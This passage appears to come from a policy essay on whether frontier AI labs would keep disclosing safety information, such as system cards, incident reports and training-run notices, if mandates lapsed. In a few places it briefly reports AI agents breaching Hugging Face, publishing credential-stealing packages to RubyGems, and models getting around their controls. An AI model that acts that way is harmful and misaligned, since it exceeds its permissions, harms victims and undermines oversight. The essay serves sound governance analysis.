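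Three retention rates can't separate the effects of six factors. The British quarterly reports had an attentive audience, a free format and a low cost, while the hospital reports had none of these, so nobody can say whether the quarterly reports survived because analysts read them or because companies could write them as they liked. Even if each factor could only be present or absent, there would be 64 combinations, and the measured cases cover three at most.

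Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because they hold more constant. The nursing homes sent all their figures to the same database, so the mandate is most likely why they reported the required figure so much more often than the others. The drug companies dealt with the same agency over both kinds of drug, though the drugs differed in more than their patents. These comparisons suggest that requiring reports increases reporting even when it takes little extra work, and that a large enough reward can partly replace a requirement.

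### How AI labs differ from the firms studied

Very few AI labs are involved. The government thought that at most 15 companies would have to report under Biden's order, and six signed the commitment of September 2026. If two of the six stopped reporting, the retention rate would fall to 67 per cent, and researchers could not tell whether this was a general decline or two separate decisions. In a small group, silence is easy to notice, which helps unraveling. But it is also easier for a small group of firms to settle on disclosing less. In Smith's model they have a reason to, because no firm is worse off in the equilibrium with less disclosure.

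These companies are also racing each other. A developer helps its rivals plan if it reveals when it will start a large training run or how much of its research is now done by AI, whereas a hospital that reports its Covid admissions doesn't help its competitors. Racing also leaves less time to write up safety tests before a release. But rivals have a motive to point out each other's omissions, as researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI did with Grok 4.

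AI gets more expert attention than most industries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and sceptics publicly examined the known facts of the Hugging Face breach and asked what was missing. But such people can examine only what leaves the company, so they cannot test a model that its developer uses only in-house.

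### What to expect from five kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | Recipient | Motive to continue | Mandates now | Likely result if they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public system cards | Customers, researchers, the public | Sales, reputation, comparison with rivals | California, with New York to follow; the EU requires a confidential report | Most large developers keep publishing, with less adverse information |
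| Advance notice of large training runs | Government, in confidence | Very little | EU notification when a model will cross its compute threshold | Notices stop soon after officials stop asking |
| Government access before release | Federal testers | Goodwill, expert help, fear of a blocked release | None in the US | Access lasts as long as officials want it and have influence |
| Incident reports | State, federal and EU offices, the public | Telling the story before someone else does | The EU; California for the gravest incidents | Firms admit what outsiders have noticed and little else |
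| Models used only inside the lab | California, in confidence | Very little | California's risk summaries; EU coverage is uncertain | Occasional announcements replace regular reports |

System cards most resemble the British quarterly reports because they are public, regular and read by professionals, and without a mandate developers could decide what to put in them. Nearly all large developers would probably still publish them a year after the mandates ended. British companies were dropping their reports faster after three years, so researchers would need to check again then and compare the same test results in old and new cards. If only the state laws went, developers selling in Europe would still have to write a risk report for the EU's AI Office. They could publish a version of it with little extra work, but they could leave out whatever they liked.

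Without a mandate, developers would have almost no reason to keep giving the government advance notice of training runs. Customers would not miss the notices, and rivals would like to read them. The closest parallel is the chemical plants' survey, which was also confidential and gave the government information about a danger before anything had gone wrong. Developers would probably still tell investors about new data centres when it suited them, but officials preparing for a dangerous model need to know the plans that companies prefer to keep private.

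Government access to AI models before release is already voluntary in the United States, so there is no mandate to withdraw, but it may be less voluntary than it looks. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers have a strong reason to give officials early access. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give the government statutory power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Without the threat of a blocked release, access would depend on what developers gain from the testers' advice and from good relations with the government as a large customer. It would also depend on the government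 having testers, and the chemical programme lost most of its experts within a year.

Incident reports are the hardest to predict, because the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Once a victim has gone public, a developer gains little by waiting. But Anthropic reported a false police tip even though the police system had already discarded it as spam and no victim was about to expose it.

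Reporting under the EU mandate has been no more consistent. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research group. But according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal, according to the same article.

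LawAI partly blames the law's wording. Legislators wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and never adapted it to the underlying models. The definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but it doesn't bind companies or courts, so a developer can read the reporting duty narrowly even while it is in force. If the duty were withdrawn, the best available benchmark for how often developers would disclose incidents that nobody else had noticed is drug companies' press releases, which mentioned about one in seven of the FDA's criticisms.

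Information about models that a company uses only internally would probably disappear faster than any other kind except notices of training runs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 article, notes that much of the best information on how far AI is automating AI research stays inside the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that better access to such information would be valuable, although new data might not settle the argument, because people who disagree also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

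California's mandate does little to make these risk assessments public. Legislators took them out of the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, so companies send summaries to the state in confidence. LawAI adds that the summaries need to contain only the assessments a developer chooses to do, so a company can tell the state less by testing less. Dye's problem therefore arises even while a mandate is in force. Companies occasionally volunteer something important, as OpenAI did about Astra before its release, but such announcements don't replace a series of figures that officials can compare from one quarter to the next.

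### Whether market pressure is enough

There is a good case that market demand can keep safety disclosures coming without a legal mandate. Businesses that build products on a model need to know how it fails, and developers that sell mainly to businesses score higher for transparency. Investors need to know about dangers that could lead to lawsuits. American manufacturers asked the EPA to keep greenhouse gas reporting because their customers use the figures. In 2026, AI developers admitted serious failures that no American law appears to have required them to disclose.

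Insurers could do more than any of these to keep reports coming. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports. An insurer that will have to pay for the next accident wants to hear about near misses too, and it can make reporting a condition of cover. That condition would still apply if a new government withdrew the legal mandate.

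Critics reply that customers, investors and insurers ask about their own losses. A bank that rents a model wants to know whether the model will leak its data. The bank has much less reason to ask whether an unreleased version could help someone make a weapon, since the harm would fall on strangers. An insurer may learn a great deal and share none of it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The best evidence for this view is that drug companies, in their announcements, were far more open about the need for a new trial than about deaths among patients.

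Each side is right about part of the evidence. Market pressure keeps firms publishing documents and gets them to disclose bad news that would come out anyway. The cases include few examples of firms volunteering serious bad news that nobody else could have found. One of the best is Anthropic's search of its own test transcripts, though Anthropic did this only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it.

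### A law that outlasts a government

Biden's order lasted until his successor's first day in office, so an act of Congress would be a better basis for a reporting duty. But a law with an expiry date can lapse without a vote to repeal it, as the chemical security programme and the protections for sharing cyber threats did. ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, following a review by GAO. The review is useful, but Congress could require it without the expiry date, and the reporting duty would then continue even if Congress was deadlocked.

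A federal law could also make disclosure more vulnerable than it is now if it replaced the state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post, reports that a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines transparency duties, audits and incident reports with a narrower override of state law, limited to three functions. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also moved in September to create disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

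If Congress overrode the state laws and a later Congress repealed the federal duty but left the override in place, developers would have no American mandate. ARI's plan avoids this by letting compliance with the federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. States could still require more. California's law already works similarly, since the state can accept a federal reporting rule that is equivalent or stricter. The state's own duty would remain law and could apply again if the federal rule were withdrawn.

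Overlapping duties are the best protection against a single repeal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so one surviving law in a large market could sustain much of the reporting. The EU's law also lets its regulators share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, which might give American officials some of the information they would lose. But the state laws could be struck down together, because the Justice Department has a task force targeting them, including California's (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state laws are also close copies of each other, so they have the same gaps.

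A legal mandate also achieves little if nobody can receive the reports. CISA closed its chemical portal because it believed its authority had ended with the mandate. Congress could prevent this kind of closure by giving an agency permanent authority, independent of any reporting mandate, to accept voluntary reports and keep old ones. That would also preserve the baseline that GAO found unusable in 2026.

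The choice of agency also affects what companies report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and distinguishes recipients that regulate from those that don't. An agency that can't fine a company may get more reports from it and loses less when enforcement powers lapse, but it also can't force a reluctant company to answer. The industry has its own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notice to the right people. A change of government wouldn't close that channel, but the Forum's members decide what to share through it.

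*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal written while Biden's order was in force, suggests giving developers a financial reason, independent of any law, to keep reporting voluntarily. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The incentive would end once the deposit was fully repaid, and the companies with the most to hide might never join.

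### What GovAI and the Carnegie Endowment proposed

GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached and the developers themselves. Since several places already had reporting duties, it concludes that the duties have important gaps. Its brief recommends seven changes:

1. Make developers report near misses.
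2. Cover incidents that happen in training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an AI agent's actions to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

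A fifth safeguard, a duty to keep records, is easy to overlook but may be among the most useful. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require reports of incidents but don't specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow. If a duty to report lapsed but a duty to keep records survived, officials could later reconstruct what had happened, which auditors could not do for the chemical plants.

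LawAI recommends that California require developers to report whenever a model gets around its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. A company can observe these events, whereas current law requires it to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold, because more efficient training will make smaller models just as dangerous. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking. This requirement would address delays like the one in Philadelphia, which a deadline that starts at discovery does not address.

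The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, its report on California's law, in November. Scott Singer and colleagues treat the law as a first step, meant mainly to produce evidence for later rules. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They stress choices the state is making now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Two of the writers work at GovAI, so Carnegie's agreement with GovAI on incident reporting is not entirely independent.

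California may widen incident reporting and base auditors inside AI companies. In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend these and other changes by 16 November, Moses reports.

### Protecting companies that report

Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Proposals to correct this vary in strength. Under the EU's code of practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. ARI would bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, but the developer could still be liable for the failure it disclosed. LawAI suggests considering a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which shields those who report from sanctions.

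To estimate how much protection a developer might need, suppose an incident would cost it $10 million in government penalties and $30 million in claims from victims, and there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders will find out even if the developer doesn't report it.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $40 million | $12 million |
| Government waives its penalty | $30 million | $12 million |
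| Government waives its penalty and victims can't use the report in court | $10.5 million | $12 million |

A company that cares only about money chooses to report only in the last row, which assumes that victims who know about the incident have a 35 per cent chance of proving their case from other evidence. Waiving the penalty is not enough, because the government can't easily forgive what the company owes to others.

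The victims in this example also do slightly better under the strongest protection than if the company stays silent. They receive $10.5 million on average instead of $9 million. They would do far better if the company reported without protection, but it would not choose to.

A mandate adds a penalty for concealment. If the government waived only its own penalty for the incident, the penalty for concealing it would have to exceed $60 million for reporting to be cheaper. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Reputation, conscience and the fear of another accident also influence companies, so some will report even when concealment would be cheaper. But small fines alone are unlikely to make companies report the worst incidents.

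### Auditors who can publish

Protection encourages companies to disclose more, and audits reduce the need to rely on those disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois requires an independent audit every year. California passed two laws on auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029.

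An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. ARI's plan would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an auditor's income that could come from one developer, and rotate auditors. The government would do all the examinations until there were enough qualified auditors, and would always do some of them. The checks would be more independent of the companies, but they would rely on the government's budget and its interest in the subject.

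Giving auditors a right to publish would help with that. If an auditor reports only to an agency, its findings go no further once the agency stops reading them. If it reports only to the company, the company decides what outsiders hear. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4, but another company might not have. ARI's plan doesn't mention such a right. The FDA's decision to release its letters to drug companies shows what it could achieve. A company that lets auditors in voluntarily can also send them away, so the right would need to be in law or in a contract that the company couldn't end at will.

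### Objections

Cost is the weakest objection to periodic reports. Commerce expected its quarterly reports to take each company about eight weeks of one person's time a year. That is trivial for the companies ARI's plan would cover, which spend at least $100 million a year on training. Continuous examinations would cost far more, and so might a broad duty to report near misses, since even Anthropic's automated filter left millions of transcripts to review. An agency could also miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones.

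Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting. Most incidents don't need an immediate report, so developers could cover them in periodic ones. In an emergency, a company could send a short notice and write the full account after dealing with the problem. Regular reports would also take away the incentive to rush a risk assessment just before a release. The overlapping duties that make disclosure durable add work, because each law has its own deadline. A common form would remove much of that work. LawAI notes that OpenAI has called for common global standards for reporting incidents.

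Security is a more serious concern. A file describing how a model escaped its controls, or how a company guards its model weights, would be valuable to a thief or a foreign government. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But every additional recipient holds another copy that someone could steal, so the overlap that protects against repeal also increases the risk of a leak. Keeping everything secret, however, would leave other developers unaware of weaknesses they may share. LawAI proposes confidential warnings to the developers at risk and anonymised findings for everyone else. That seems reasonable for incidents, though there are so few companies that readers will often guess which one a finding describes.

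The hardest objection to answer is that reports can be used in lawsuits. A report of a near miss can later prove that a company knew about a danger before anyone was hurt, so the reports that could prevent the most harm are among the riskiest for a company to write. But if the law shields reports completely, a careless developer could report each failure, change nothing and still be protected.

EPA's Audit Policy is a compromise because it excludes repeated violations and serious harm and requires the company to fix the problem. Under California's voluntary audit law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability. Neither would reassure a developer much after an incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach. The pilot GovAI suggests would at least let a regulator find out whether protected companies report more, although there are so few developers that one company's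 decision to take part could determine the result.
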